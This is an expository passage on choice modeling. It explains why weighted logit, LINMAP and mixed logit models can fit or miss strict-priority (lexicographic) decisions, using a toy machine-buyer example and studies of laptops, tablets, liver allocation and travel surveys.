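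In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior distribution, which describes what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. A constant of 0.05 corresponds to a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 10 for each weight. Other priors influence the result less. The statistician Andrew Gelman and others recommended the Cauchy distribution in 2008 because its heavy tails allow for large weights. Those tails also leave it without a mean, and Ghosh and colleagues asked whether the weights have a mean once the data are taken into account.

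Their answer depends on what they call a solitary separator, an attribute that separates the data completely or quasi-completely on its own. If every weight has an independent Cauchy prior, an attribute's weight has a posterior mean (its average after the data have updated the prior) if and only if the attribute is not a solitary separator. For an error-free strict-priority buyer, the priority attribute, safety, is always a solitary separator because the buyer never chooses the less safe machine. Increasing the safety weight never makes such choices less probable, so they don't thin the prior's heavy upper tail. The posterior mean of the safety weight therefore does not exist, however many choices the analyst collects.

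A computer simulation of the posterior would still return a number for that average, but the number would not converge as the simulation ran longer. For separated data, Ghosh and colleagues recommend priors with lighter tails, such as the normal distribution, because these keep the weights more reasonable in size and predict about as well. Such priors solve the numerical problem, but the size of the safety weight then comes largely from the prior, so the exchange rate is still not a measurement of the buyer.

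### When the buyer sometimes makes mistakes

Real choices contain errors, which can give the likelihood a maximum at finite weights. Suppose the buyer means to follow the priority rule but picks the wrong machine 10% of the time, whatever the pair. In a large sample with equal numbers of the three pairs, the unpenalized logit model gives weights of about 2.31 and 0.136, an exchange rate of 17. The next table adds other error rates and compares the model's predictions for the tie pairs with what the buyer does.

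| Error rate | Safety weight | Output weight | Exchange rate | Better choice in tie pairs: model | Better choice in tie pairs: buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.1 | 2.31 | 5.7 | 91% | 99% |
| 5% | 3.75 | 0.373 | 10 | 59% | 95% |
| 10% | 2.31 | 0.136 | 17 | 53% | 90% |
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.056 | 25 | 51% | 80% |

In this example, the more mistakes the buyer makes, the more safety seems to matter relative to output, even though the buyer's priorities are the same in every row. The exchange rate changes because the logit model assumes that errors become rarer as the utility gap widens, and this buyer's errors do not follow that pattern.

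At a 10% error rate, weights of about 11 and 2.2 would give the correct probability of 90% for both (1, −4) and (0, 1). But the gap in (1, 4) would then be almost 20, making the predicted probability of a mistake there almost zero. Since the buyer makes that mistake one time in ten, the average log loss would be 0.88. The best-fitting weights halve this loss to 0.44 by shrinking the output weight, which brings the gaps in (1, 4) and (1, −4) closer together. The model then gives the buyer's preferred machine a probability of 95% in (1, 4) and 85% in (1, −4), compared with the true 90%. Predictions for the tie pairs suffer most, because they depend only on the output weight.

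The hit rate shows none of this, because a correct prediction counts the same whether the model gave it a probability of 53% or 99%. All the fits in the table rank the machines in every pair as the priority rule does. At a 10% error rate, the model therefore has a hit rate of 90% on each kind of pair, and no model could do better, because the other 10% of choices are random mistakes.

A calibration check compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. The analyst collects the choices where the model gave its favored machine a probability of about 53% and counts how often the buyer chose that machine. In the tie pairs this happens 90% of the time. With 100 such pairs, chance would typically move the observed frequency by only about five percentage points, so a difference of 37 points is unmistakable. An overall comparison also shows the problem, since the predicted probabilities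 average 78% and the hit rate is 90%. The analyst has to include the tie pairs, because the conflict pairs alone show a gap that is much easier to miss, with 85% predicted and 90% observed.

Passing a calibration check would still not validate the exchange rate. At a 1% error rate, the model's predictions are closer to the buyer's behavior, but the exchange rate is 5.7. This is close to the largest-margin value, which is determined by the choice of pairs.

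### A method that fails to find weights that exist

The logit fits put the machines in the right order but get the probabilities wrong. Other methods can get the order wrong. Kohli and Jedidi ran a simulation with LINMAP, which uses linear programming to estimate weights from comparisons, without a model of probabilities. The simulated respondents followed a standard priority rule, one of three variants of it, or a compensatory model. Each respondent compared every pair of 24 or 32 products with five or eight attributes, making 276 or 496 choices. Kohli and Jedidi reversed 5% or 20% of these choices at random. They simulated 20 respondents for each combination of conditions and fitted all five kinds of model to each respondent's choices.

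For respondents with a standard priority rule and 5% of choices reversed, LINMAP's average hit rate was between 0.50 and 0.89, depending on the design, and the fitted priority model's was between 0.91 and 0.95. With 20% reversed, LINMAP's was between 0.49 and 0.75 and the priority model's was between 0.64 and 0.80. Kohli and Jedidi calculated these hit rates on the same choices they used for fitting, so a model with the correct order would score about 0.95 with 5% reversed and 0.80 with 20% reversed.

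LINMAP did not find weights that fit the priority choices, although such weights existed. Every priority order over these products has a weighted sum that reproduces it, so the best weighted sum must fit at least as well as the best priority rule. LINMAP is not a poor method in general. For respondents with a compensatory model and 5% of choices reversed, it reached 0.89 to 0.92, against 0.80 to 0.83 for the standard priority model.

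In the simulation, when the priority choices contained no errors, LINMAP assigned a positive weight to the most important attribute and zero to all the others. Of 160 runs with errors in the choices, 53% gave a positive weight to only one attribute and another 17% to two. Kohli and Jedidi's explanation is that LINMAP assumes a cardinal utility scale, which priority choices do not determine.

The three machine pairs suggest how this happens in practice. LINMAP adds up how far the utility gap falls below zero in each pair that the model gets wrong, rather than counting the wrong predictions. A pair in which both machines score the same adds nothing, because its gap is exactly zero. Putting all the weight on safety therefore has a total error of zero, even though it leaves (0, 1) undecided, and so does every exchange rate of 4 or more. Linear programming usually returns a solution at the edge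 of the set of equally good ones. One edge is all weight on safety, and the other is an exchange rate of exactly 4, which leaves (1, −4) undecided. The weights that predict all three choices lie between these edges.

Stopping after one attribute can greatly reduce the hit rate. If 32 products divide evenly between two levels of the most important attribute, 240 of the 496 pairs tie on it. A model that uses only this attribute can't decide those pairs, so it can predict at most the other 256 correctly, or 52% of the total. That is close to the lowest hit rates in the simulation, though other designs and attributes with more levels would leave fewer ties.

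Kohli and Jedidi's procedure avoids the problem by counting reversals, the pairs that a candidate order predicts wrongly. It first selects the attribute that causes the fewest reversals, then adds the one that causes the fewest in combination with the first, and so on. They prove that if some order predicts all the choices, the procedure finds one. This guarantee does not hold when the data contain errors. *Randomized Algorithms for Lexicographic Inference* (Kohli, Boughanmi and Kohli, 2019) shows that finding the best order is then NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. It proposes approximate methods that predicted people's choices of tablet computers better than a logit model did.

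An analyst also cannot reliably infer the priority order from LINMAP's weights. Kohli and Jedidi ranked the attributes by how much each could change the fitted utility and compared this ranking with the true order. For respondents with a standard priority rule, the average Kendall's tau was 0.61 when 5% of choices were reversed and 0.34 when 20% were. The average over both error levels was 0.48, compared with 0.87 for Kohli and Jedidi's own procedure on the same kind of data.

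## Fit and prediction within the tested range

A weighted model can predict a strict-priority decider's choices well even if its weights do not reproduce the priority order. When machines differ only in safety and output, reproducing the machine buyer's order takes an exchange rate (the amount of output that offsets one grade of safety) above 4. A model with a rate of 2 still matches the buyer's choices on 93.5% of all pairs of machines, because the rate does not affect its prediction for most pairs.

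### Why moderate weights already fit

One machine dominates another if it is at least as good on both attributes and better on at least one. In 200 of the 300 pairs, one machine dominates the other. These are the 50 tie pairs and the 150 pairs in which the safer machine has at least as much output. The buyer always chooses the dominant machine, and any weighted model with positive weights predicts that choice. Even a model that weighted a grade of output a hundred times as heavily as a grade of safety would predict these 200 choices correctly, for a hit rate of 67%.

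A model with positive weights can therefore make wrong predictions only on the 100 conflict pairs. Suppose one machine is a grades safer than the other and c grades worse on output. A model with an exchange rate of r predicts that the decider will choose the safer machine if r × a is greater than c, scores the two equally if r × a equals c, and otherwise predicts the less safe one. There are 5 − a ways to pick two safety grades that are a apart and 5 − c ways to pick two output grades that are c apart, so (5 − a)(5 − c) pairs have these differences.

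At an exchange rate of 2, the model is wrong on the 4 × 2 = 8 pairs of type (1, −3) and the 4 × 1 = 4 pairs of type (1, −4). It scores the machines equally in the 12 pairs of type (1, −2) and the three of type (2, −4). If each tie counts as half an error, the model makes 12 + 7.5 = 19.5 errors on the 100 conflict pairs. The table gives the results for four exchange rates.

| Exchange rate | Conflict pairs wrong | Conflict pairs scored equally | Error rate on conflict pairs | Hit rate on all pairs |
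|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 30 | 50% | 83.3% |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 19.5% | 93.5% |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 8% | 97.3% |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 2% | 99.3% |

With equal weights, the model does no better than a coin toss on the conflict pairs, yet its overall hit rate is 83%. Doubling the exchange rate from 2 to 4 adds less than six percentage points. For any model with positive weights,

hit rate = 1 − (share of conflict pairs) × (error rate on conflict pairs).

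An analyst can therefore raise the hit rate by including fewer conflict pairs, without improving the model. At an exchange rate of 2, the hit rate would be 98% if one pair in ten were a conflict pair and 80.5% if all of them were.

Dominance becomes less common as the number of attributes grows. With quietness as a third attribute, there are 125 machines and 7,750 pairs, and one machine dominates the other in 42% of pairs, down from 67% with two attributes. Equal weights now agree with the buyer on 76% of pairs. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 agree on 91.5%, although they are far less steep than the weights of 25, 5 and 1 that reproduce the order exactly.

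### Rules that weighted sums can imitate

The priority rule and every positively weighted sum are monotone, meaning that improving an attribute never makes an option less attractive. Louviere and Meyer, in *Formal Choice Models of Informal Choices*, attribute the success of simple linear models to this property, citing a 1974 paper by Dawes and Corrigan. They write that a linear model will mimic many noncompensatory rules if attributes have monotone effects and are not as negatively correlated as possible. Adding interactions between attributes then improves fit and prediction very little.

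Louviere and Meyer invented 15 pizza buyers, each with a fixed rule such as "yes if the price is low and the crust is thin", and applied the rules to all 16 combinations of four yes-or-no attributes. One logit model for all 15 buyers, with a single weight per attribute, explained 73% of the variation in how many buyers said yes to each pizza. They expect many analysts would accept this fit and look no further. But the model's errors were systematically related to the attributes, even after they added interactions between pairs of attributes.

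These buyers screened pizzas and did not rank attributes, so the example is not about strict priorities. It also measures fit on the same choices used to estimate the weights. Still, it shows that fitting can produce a sensible-looking weight for every attribute even when no buyer trades one attribute off against another.

### When better safety means lower output

Safety and output are uncorrelated across the full grid of machines. In real markets the correlation is often negative, because products that are worse on everything don't sell. If only the five machines whose two grades add up to 4 stay on the market, from (0, 4) to (4, 0), then all ten pairs are conflict pairs, and each extra grade of safety comes with one less grade of output.

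In this market a small error in the weights can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. A model with an exchange rate of 1.1 predicts all ten choices correctly, and one with 0.9 predicts none. On the full grid, the same two models have hit rates of 88% and 78%. The gap is wider in this market because it has no dominated machines, and so none of the easy pairs that both models predict correctly.

The model can still fit well when the correlation is negative. The buyer's choices are still separable, and an exchange rate of 2 predicts all ten choices among the five machines correctly, which is better than it does on the full grid. It does so because every trade-off among these machines is one for one. If the only machines for sale were (4, 0) and (3, 4), the model would predict the single choice wrongly. Its accuracy therefore depends on both the share of conflict pairs and how much less output the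 safer machine has in them.

This helps explain why Louviere and Meyer make an exception for strongly negative correlations. They cite work by Johnson, Meyer and Ghose from the late 1980s on when compensatory models can stand in for other rules. Errors in the weights may matter more under such correlations, but the exception doesn't prove that linear models must fail on priority choices.

A negative correlation may also change how people decide. According to Hauser and colleagues, mistakes matter less when every option is a reasonable compromise, so simple rules perform better. But in a small choice set, the options become close in overall value and the decision gets harder, which leads people to weigh more attributes against each other. A researcher who removes dominated options to make a test more informative could therefore have fewer strict-priority deciders to test.

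### Choosing from larger sets

People tend to use simple rules more when they have many options. Johnson and Meyer (1984), in *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, examined how this affects a compensatory model. They had people choose apartments from sets of different sizes, fitted logit models to the choices and analyzed protocols, which are records of how people decide.

As Johnson and Meyer had predicted, both the attributes people used and the logit weights changed with the size of the set. They had also expected the model to predict less accurately when it misrepresented the decision process, but the data did not support this.

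A model with the wrong weights can still predict the machine buyer's choices well as sets grow. With weights of 2.5 and 1, the model agrees with the buyer on 96% of pairs, 94% of all possible sets of three machines, and 92% of sets of five and sets of ten. The hit rate from guessing falls much further, from 50% with two machines to 10% with ten. A larger set is more likely to contain a machine with high grades on both attributes, which the buyer and the model both choose.

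In this example the buyer's rule stays the same, whereas Johnson and Meyer's participants seem to have adapted theirs. Their result shows that stable accuracy is poor evidence of stable weights, because weights can change a lot with little effect on accuracy. Similarly, an exchange rate of 2 predicts the machine buyer's choices almost as well as one of 4. Their result doesn't show that weights fitted to small sets would predict choices from large ones, because the weights could differ between set sizes.

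### Laptops

The 69 MBA students in Kohli and Jedidi's study each rated 16 laptops on a scale from 1 to 100. The laptops varied in price, memory, brand, processor speed and disk size, with two or three levels of each. Kohli and Jedidi turned each student's ratings into comparisons between pairs and fitted a linear model and four types of priority rule.

A student was assigned to the linear model only if it fitted the student's choices significantly better than the most flexible priority rule did. This left 46 students with a priority rule. The plain rule was adequate for 14, and 28 needed a satisficing rule, which treats some levels of an attribute as equally good. The other four had rules that ranked individual levels, such as "Dell" or "low price", instead of whole attributes.

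To test prediction, Kohli and Jedidi removed one laptop at a time, refitted the models to the other 15 and predicted how the missing laptop would compare with each of them. For the 46 students, the average Kendall's tau was 0.77 for the linear model and 0.78 for the assigned priority rule. These values correspond to hit rates of 88.5% and 89%, a difference of about one in the 240 comparisons predicted for each student.

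The linear model fitted the complete data slightly better. Averaging Kohli and Jedidi's results over the 46 students gives a tau of about 0.89 for the linear model and 0.86 for the priority rules. The linear model's accuracy therefore fell more when it was used to predict a new laptop, as one would expect if some of its extra flexibility had gone into fitting chance patterns in the ratings.

Two features of the design favor the priority rules. Kohli and Jedidi used all 16 laptops to decide which type of rule suited each student, so the holdout laptop had already influenced the choice of model. The assignment procedure also rejects a priority rule only when there is significant evidence against it, which favors priority rules when there is little data.

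Kohli and Jedidi ran a simulation with 24 products and five attributes. With 20% of choices reversed, the procedure wrongly assigned a priority rule to nine of 20 simulated respondents who used a compensatory model. With 5% reversed, it did so for three of 20. The students rated only 16 laptops, so the group of 46 probably includes some who were weighing attributes.

A linear model that predicts well can still give the wrong order of priorities. For the 28 students with satisficing rules, Kohli and Jedidi also ran an ordinary regression on the ratings, ranked the attributes by how much each could change the predicted rating, and used this ranking as a priority order. Its average tau with the students' actual preferences was 0.65, compared with 0.88 for the order that their own procedure found. These values correspond to hit rates of 82.5% and 94%.

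For individual students, the tau ranged from 0.35 to 0.83 with the regression order and from 0.73 to 1 with the order found by searching directly for the best fit. Both ranges measure fit to the ratings used in the estimation, so they don't test prediction. The direct search also had an obvious advantage on this measure. Even so, the gap is large enough to make regression weights a poor guide to which attribute a student looked at first.

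### Tablets

Kohli and colleagues found a clearer advantage for priority rules in data from 137 people interested in buying a tablet computer. Each person made 15 choices from sets of three tablets, which varied in brand, screen size, disk capacity, memory, battery life and price. No tablet dominated the others in its set, so the data had none of the easy comparisons that raise hit rates on the machine grid.

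Each choice gave two comparisons, between the chosen tablet and each rejected one. Kohli and colleagues held out two of each person's 30 comparisons and fitted the models to the rest. Their main benchmark was mixed logit, in which each person has their own weights, drawn from a common distribution. Other people's choices can therefore help fill gaps in one person's data. The other four methods in the table search for a priority order of attribute levels for each person. Kohli and colleagues repeated the holdout test 100 times for mixed logit and ten times for each of the other methods.

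| Method | Hit rate in sample | Hit rate on holdout choices |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed logit | 0.844 | 0.764 |
| Adding the best level one at a time | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| Swapping levels while this improves the fit | 0.915 | 0.768 |
| Ordering levels by estimated importance | 0.923 | 0.808 |
| Best of 1,000 random orders based on those estimates | 0.947 | 0.818 |

The best priority method correctly predicted about five more holdout comparisons in every hundred than mixed logit did. The swapping method also produced priority orders, but its holdout hit rate was practically the same as mixed logit's. Swapping fitted the data better than adding levels one at a time but predicted less well. A priority model's success therefore depends on how the analyst finds the order as well as on whether people follow one.

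Kohli and colleagues also fitted a separate logit model to each person's choices. The models predicted almost all the choices used for fitting but only 76% of the holdout choices. Each model had 18 weights for 30 comparisons. In large data sets, a model with that many weights per comparison can fit even coin-flip choices perfectly. This may not hold exactly here, because 30 comparisons are few and those from the same choice are not independent. Still, the near-perfect fit is very weak evidence of how these people chose.

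The same caution applies to priority rules. The best method found an order that correctly predicted all 30 comparisons for 53 of the 137 people. Some of these perfect fits must have been luck, because the method's average hit rate fell by 13 percentage points on holdout choices, compared with 8 for mixed logit.

When a single model was used for all 137 people, the best priority rule correctly predicted 67.6% of holdout comparisons and the logit model 60.2%. No single ranking of the tablets could have exceeded about 73% in sample, because people chose differently between the same two tablets.

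### Was mixed logit able to represent the priorities?

Mixed logit's lower score is more likely due to how it shares information between people than to an inability to represent priorities, since weighted sums can reproduce any priority order over finitely many levels. With few choices per person, mixed logit pulls everyone's weights toward the group average. The steep weights of a strict-priority decider lie far from that average, particularly if different people put different attributes first.

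However, mixed logit cannot always approximate a population's choices closely. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) proves that models such as mixed logit can approximate as closely as desired every population, whatever its mix of rankings over the options, only if the options' attribute vectors are affinely independent. That is, no option's attributes are a weighted average of the others', with weights that add up to 1 and may be negative.

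Three machines with grades of (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4) break this condition, because the second is the average of the other two. Its utility in a linear model is always halfway between theirs, so the model can never rank it first. With two attributes, at most three machines can meet the condition. But the problem arises only for rankings that no weighted sum can produce, and a weighted sum can produce the machine buyer's ranking.

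### Smartphones and a contrary result

Yee and colleagues tested priority rules on 339 people's preferences for smartphones and on data from an earlier study of 201 computer buyers. For the smartphones, they collected both full rankings and rankings of only the phones respondents would consider. They compared a priority rule over individual features with two compensatory models. Kohli and Jedidi report that about two-thirds of the smartphone respondents used lexicographic rules, a similar proportion to that in their own study. Priority rules also predicted holdout data better than some standard compensatory models.

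By contrast, *Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences* reports an online experiment from 2009 in which standard conjoint analysis was more accurate overall on holdout data than the same type of method for finding priority orders. The experiment used both a rating task and a ranking task, and the priority model predicted rankings better than it predicted ratings.

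### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from the task. People rating products have to judge each one as a whole, while people choosing between two products can stop at the first attribute on which they differ. Hauser and colleagues report that people decide more lexicographically when they choose than when they adjust one option until it is as good as another (matching). The priority model performed better on rankings than on ratings, which fits this pattern. But priority rules still did as well as the linear model for two-thirds of the laptop students, who gave ratings, so the task cannot be the whole explanation.

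The number of products and features probably matters too. Hauser and colleagues expect people to use simple rules when they face many products with many features, have little time or are at an early stage of a decision, and to weigh features when few options are left. A car buyer may reject hundreds of models on one or two features and then carefully compare the last five. Researchers would find strict priorities if they studied the first stage but not if they studied the second, even with the same participants.

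The competing models also differ from study to study. In the laptop study the linear model came from LINMAP, which often fails to recover priority choices in simulations. The tablet study used mixed logit, and the 2009 experiment used conventional conjoint analysis. Priority models also vary in flexibility. A rule that can rank "iPad" above "at most $399" and both above the other brands is far more flexible than one that ranks whole attributes in a strict order. With only the strict order, Kohli and Jedidi would have found limited support for priorities, because its average fit across all 69 students was a tau of 0.75, against 0.90 for the linear model.

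The studies differ in several of these respects at once, so their hit rates don't show which difference matters most. The rates also aren't directly comparable, because the tablet study's 82% comes from sets without dominated options, while the laptop study's 89% comes from comparisons that could include them. The higher rate is therefore not evidence that people are more predictable when they buy laptops.

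### The rule behind a human choice

In a simulation, the researcher sets the respondent's rule and can check whether a method finds it. With human respondents, nobody knows the true rule, so even if a study shows that one model predicted better than another, the better model may still describe the wrong process.

Restricting a weighted sum to priority orders can improve its predictions when data are scarce, even if the restriction is false, because a restricted model has less freedom to fit noise. A priority rule could therefore predict holdout choices better than a logit model even for people who do weigh attributes. Mixed logit could also predict better than a priority rule for people who follow strict priorities, because it uses other people's choices as well as the individual's own.

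Noise makes the two kinds of decider harder to tell apart. When Kohli and Jedidi simulated compensatory respondents and reversed 20% of their choices, the linear model's hit rates were between 0.74 and 0.76. The most flexible priority rule, which was the wrong model for these respondents, had hit rates between 0.71 and 0.74. With real respondents, an analyst could easily take such a small gap as a sign that both models were adequate.

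Some kinds of data cannot distinguish even quite different decision rules. Hauser and colleagues point out that a list of the products someone would consider does not distinguish a lexicographic rule from a conjunctive one, which accepts every product that meets a set of minimum standards. A person who ranks hybrids first and crash safety second, and stops there, may produce the same list as one who requires both. The two rules can be distinguished only when the person also ranks the products on the list.

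### What holdout choices add

Holdout choices guard against overfitting, as the separate logit models in the tablet study show, but they are much less effective at detecting a wrong rule. With weights of 2.5 and 1, the model disagrees with the machine buyer on 12 of the 300 pairs. If an analyst draws 20 different pairs at random as a holdout set, there is a 43% chance that the set includes none of the 12 and the model gets a perfect score. If the analyst draws the 20 from the conflict pairs only, the chance falls to 6%.

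A larger holdout set helps distinguish the models only if the design contains pairs on which they disagree. In the laptop study, the holdout laptops came from the same 16 products and had the same three prices, from $1,999 to $2,895. The holdout tablets came from the same 350 product descriptions as the rest and cost between $169 and $499. Both studies therefore tested interpolation, and the similar scores of the linear and priority models for laptops can't be generalized to trade-offs larger than those the students saw.

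## Predictions for trade-offs outside the tested range

Suppose the manufacturer launches a machine with far higher output than any the buyer has seen. An analyst who fitted weights to the buyer's earlier choices now has to predict a choice that involves a larger trade-off than any in the data. If choosing the safer machine means giving up enough output, the weighted model stops predicting that choice, but the strict-priority buyer still makes it.

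### The reversal point

Take a conflict pair in which one machine is a grades safer and c grades worse on output. The model's utility gap is wa − vc, so the model predicts the less safe machine when

c > (w/v) × a.

The right-hand side, which is the exchange rate multiplied by the gain on the priority attribute, is the reversal point. The largest-margin weights for output differences of up to four grades are 5 and 1. With these weights, the reversal point is 5 for one grade of safety and 10 for two. The model predicts the buyer's choice correctly in (1, −4), scores the machines equally in (1, −5) and predicts the wrong choice in (1, −6).

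The errors begin just outside the tested range because the largest-margin exchange rate is only one more than the largest output difference tested. Testing larger differences would move the reversal point but not eliminate it.

A smaller gain in safety has a lower reversal point. If the manufacturer starts awarding half grades, the model wrongly predicts that the decider will give up half a grade of safety once the output loss exceeds 2.5, as in (0.5, −3) and (0.5, −4). The ratio of output lost to safety gained never exceeded 4 in the tested pairs, but it is 8 in (0.5, −4). An analyst who checked only that each new machine's grades fell between the old minimum and maximum would miss this. Output differences of three and four grades were common in the data, and a safety grade of 2.5 lies between two tested grades.

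The model can also mispredict a choice when each difference is within the tested range but the combined loss is larger than any tested. Suppose the buyer also considers quietness, and the analyst tests pairs in which the safer machine is up to four grades worse on output or on quietness, but never on both. With tie pairs that differ by one grade of output or one of quietness, the largest-margin weights are 5, 1 and 1. A machine that is one grade safer but three grades worse on both lower attributes then gains 5 points and loses 6, so the model wrongly predicts that the buyer will reject it.

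A general accuracy check on the new machines might not reveal the problem. If the output scale grows from 4 to 10, there are 55 possible machines and 1,485 pairs. A model with weights of 5 and 1 gets 60 of these pairs wrong and ties on another 27, for a hit rate of 95%. But it is wrong on every pair where the safer machine is one grade safer and more than five lower on output.

### Errors that grow more confident

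In a logit model, each additional grade of output lost reduces the odds of choosing the safer machine by the same factor, so the predicted probability keeps falling past the reversal point. For the buyer who makes a mistake 10% of the time, whatever the pair, fitting the model to equal numbers of (1, 4), (1, −4) and (0, 1) gave weights of about 2.31 for safety and 0.136 for output. One grade of safety therefore has a reversal point of 17 grades of output. The table compares the model's predictions with this buyer's behavior.

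| Output loss for one grade of safety | Safer machine: model | Safer machine: buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 85% | 90% |
| 10 | 72% | 90% |
| 17 | 50% | 90% |
| 25 | 25% | 90% |
| 40 | 4% | 90% |

At a loss of 40 grades, the fitted model's average log loss is 2.9. An analyst who knew nothing about the buyer would do better, with a log loss of 0.69, by giving each of the two options a 50% probability.

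Acting only on confident predictions would make matters worse. If the analyst ignores every prediction with a probability below 90%, this removes all the conflict pairs one safety grade apart that the model predicts correctly. Among pairs one grade apart, it leaves only the easy predictions, in which the safer machine has at least as much output, and the wrong predictions at output losses of 34 grades or more.

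With a large sample, confidence intervals would not reveal the error either. They show how much the estimated weights might vary between samples, assuming the logit model is correct. More choices of the same three kinds would narrow the interval around the wrong prediction of 4%.

A more consistent buyer can produce a worse forecast. With a 1% error rate, the estimated weights were 13.1 and 2.31, so the reversal point is only 5.7 grades. At a loss of ten grades, this model gives the safer machine a probability of about 1 in 22,000, although the buyer chooses it 99% of the time. The model fitted to the less consistent buyer still predicts that choice, with a probability of 72%.

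### Need and benefit in liver allocation

Hüyük and colleagues fitted a weighted model and a priority model to the same real decisions about allocating donated livers in the United States. The two models have very different implications for large trade-offs. The data cover 4,070 patients on the waiting list in 2019 and 3,942 organs. Hüyük and colleagues counted each allocation as a preference for the recipient over every other patient who could have received that liver. This produced 2,450,718 preferences, or about 620 per organ, so the data contain far fewer independent decisions than preferences.

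Two estimates from statistical models of survival described each possible match between a patient and an organ. The patient's need was greater the fewer days the patient would survive without a transplant. The benefit was the number of days the available organ would add to the patient's life.

Their priority model, LORI (Lexicographically-Ordered Reward Inference), has several reward functions in order of priority. Each function rᵢ has a threshold, εᵢ, for how large a difference must be to count. The probability that option x is significantly better than option y on function i is

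P(x better on i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ))),

where αᵢ determines how consistent the comparisons are. A difference exactly equal to the threshold has a probability of one half of counting as significant. Swapping x and y gives the probability that x is significantly worse, and the remaining probability is that of no significant difference. With two reward functions,

P(x over y) = P(x better on 1) + P(no significant difference on 1) × P(x better on 2).

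The second function therefore matters only to the extent that the first leaves the comparison undecided. With a single reward function and a threshold of zero, LORI becomes the ordinary logit model.

Fitted to the liver data, the single-reward model was

r = 0.0086 × benefit + 0.0137 × need.

In the model, one day of need is worth about 1.6 days of benefit (0.0137/0.0086). If one patient would survive 65 days less than another without a transplant, the model favors the second patient only when the transplant would give them at least about 104 more days of benefit than the first.

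LORI estimated two functions:

r₁ = 0.0001 × benefit + 0.0139 × need

r₂ = 0.0562 × benefit + 0.0002 × need

The first function depends almost entirely on need, and the second almost entirely on benefit. Their thresholds were 0.8944 and 1.8830. Dividing each threshold by the main weight in its function gives about 64 days of need and 34 days of benefit. Hüyük and colleagues conclude that no difference in benefit can outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days.

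Suppose patient A would survive 100 fewer days than patient B without a transplant, but B would gain 1,000 more days from the organ than A would. The single-reward model gives A a probability of about 1 in 1,400 of receiving it, while LORI gives A about 60%. LORI's figure would be only slightly higher if B's extra benefit were 159 days, at which the single-reward model gives the two patients equal chances.

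LORI's priority is not perfectly strict, because benefit has a small weight in the first function. When the patients' needs differ by 70 days, an extra benefit of roughly two years for the less needy patient would lower the needier patient's probability of being chosen to one half. When they differ by 100 days, the extra benefit would have to be more than 13 years. These figures are rough, since Hüyük and colleagues report the benefit weight, 0.0001, to only one significant digit.

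The allocation rules are the best support for LORI's account. The US system offers livers to patients according to the MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which measures how sick patients are, not how much they would gain from a transplant. Clinicians can then decline an offer and wait for an organ that suits their patient better. Hüyük and colleagues point out that need therefore enters the process before benefit. The "decider" is thus a national ranking rule combined with the decisions of many clinicians, and it is possible that none of them applied the 65-day threshold.

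The fit to the data is weaker evidence because LORI includes the single-reward model as a special case, so its best fit to the same data must be at least as good. Hüyük and colleagues report holdout tests for simulated cancer treatments but not for the liver data. They did not test either liver model on new cases with more extreme combinations of need and benefit.

The exchange rate also depends on how the attributes are defined. Benefit is expected survival with the transplant minus expected survival without it, so a patient who would die sooner without a transplant has both greater need and greater benefit. If we instead describe patients by need and expected survival with the transplant, the same single-reward model has weights of 0.0223 on need and 0.0086 on survival. Its exchange rate rises from 1.6 to 2.6, although its predictions don't change. In LORI's first function, need dominates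 under either description.

### Steep exchange rates that look like strict priorities

The opposite mistake is to infer a strict priority when the decider only has a steep exchange rate. Suppose a second machine buyer values one grade of safety as much as ten grades of output. On the original scales, no machine can be more than four grades better on output, so this buyer makes the same choices as the strict-priority buyer in all 300 pairs. In general, a decider looks strict if the exchange rate multiplied by the smallest tested gain on the priority attribute exceeds the largest tested loss on the lower-priority one.

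If an analyst concluded that this buyer followed a priority rule, their predictions would be wrong once gaining one grade of safety meant losing more than ten grades of output. The model with weights of 5 and 1 would predict those choices correctly but would be wrong about losses of six to nine grades, where the priority rule is correct. The original choices show only that the exchange rate is above 4, so they give the analyst no reason to prefer either forecast.

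Transport researchers often encounter this problem when they ask travelers to choose between hypothetical trips. Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007), in *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, analyzed three Norwegian surveys with 278, 879 and 1,105 respondents. Each respondent answered several sequences of six or nine choices between two trips. Killi and colleagues called a respondent's answers lexicographic if the respondent always chose the trip that was best on the same attribute throughout a sequence. Between 21% and 41% of respondents did so, depending on the survey and sequence.

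Most of the trips differed by no more than 25% in either direction from the respondent's usual one. For a usual trip that takes 30 minutes and costs €2, the smallest difference in time between two trips would be 7.5 minutes and the largest difference in price €1. If the trips were otherwise equal, the respondent would never have to pay more than €8 per hour saved. Anyone who valued an hour at more than €8 would always choose the faster trip and appear to put time first.

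Killi and colleagues conclude that most of the lexicographic answers came from steep exchange rates combined with ranges that were too narrow. In the survey of car commuters, 77% of these answers came from people who had said beforehand that the difference between the attribute's best and worst levels was "very important", while 42% of other respondents had said so. People with higher incomes were more likely to always choose by travel time, and public transport users with lower incomes by price, as expected if people were weighing time against money.

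The same evidence is also compatible with strict priorities. Someone who puts time first would also call a difference in time very important, and income could influence which attribute a person puts first. Of the respondents who named a single decisive attribute and explained why, most said that the other attributes were of little importance, and fewer than 10% cited a large difference on the decisive attribute. But most people with lexicographic answers said that several attributes had been decisive. Low response rates, between 17.5% and 31.5%, add to the uncertainty.

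Consistency between sequences is not a reliable test of strict priority either, because a strict traveler can make mistakes. In each of the three car-commuter sequences, 17% to 22% of respondents always chose the faster trip, but only 8.3% did so in all three. A strict-priority traveler who made a mistake in 5% of choices would have a 63% chance of choosing the faster trip in all nine choices of one sequence, but only a 25% chance of doing so in all 27. Mistakes alone could therefore explain a drop of about this size.

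Whether an analyst overestimates or underestimates an attribute's value can depend on why people gave lexicographic answers. Killi and colleagues note that if people simplify the task by looking at one attribute, the analyst will overestimate how much they value it. If the range was too narrow for people who care a great deal about that attribute, the analyst may underestimate its value. They acknowledge that they could have distinguished strict thresholds from steep exchange rates by giving different groups different ranges, but their surveys did not include this comparison.

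### Studies that changed the range

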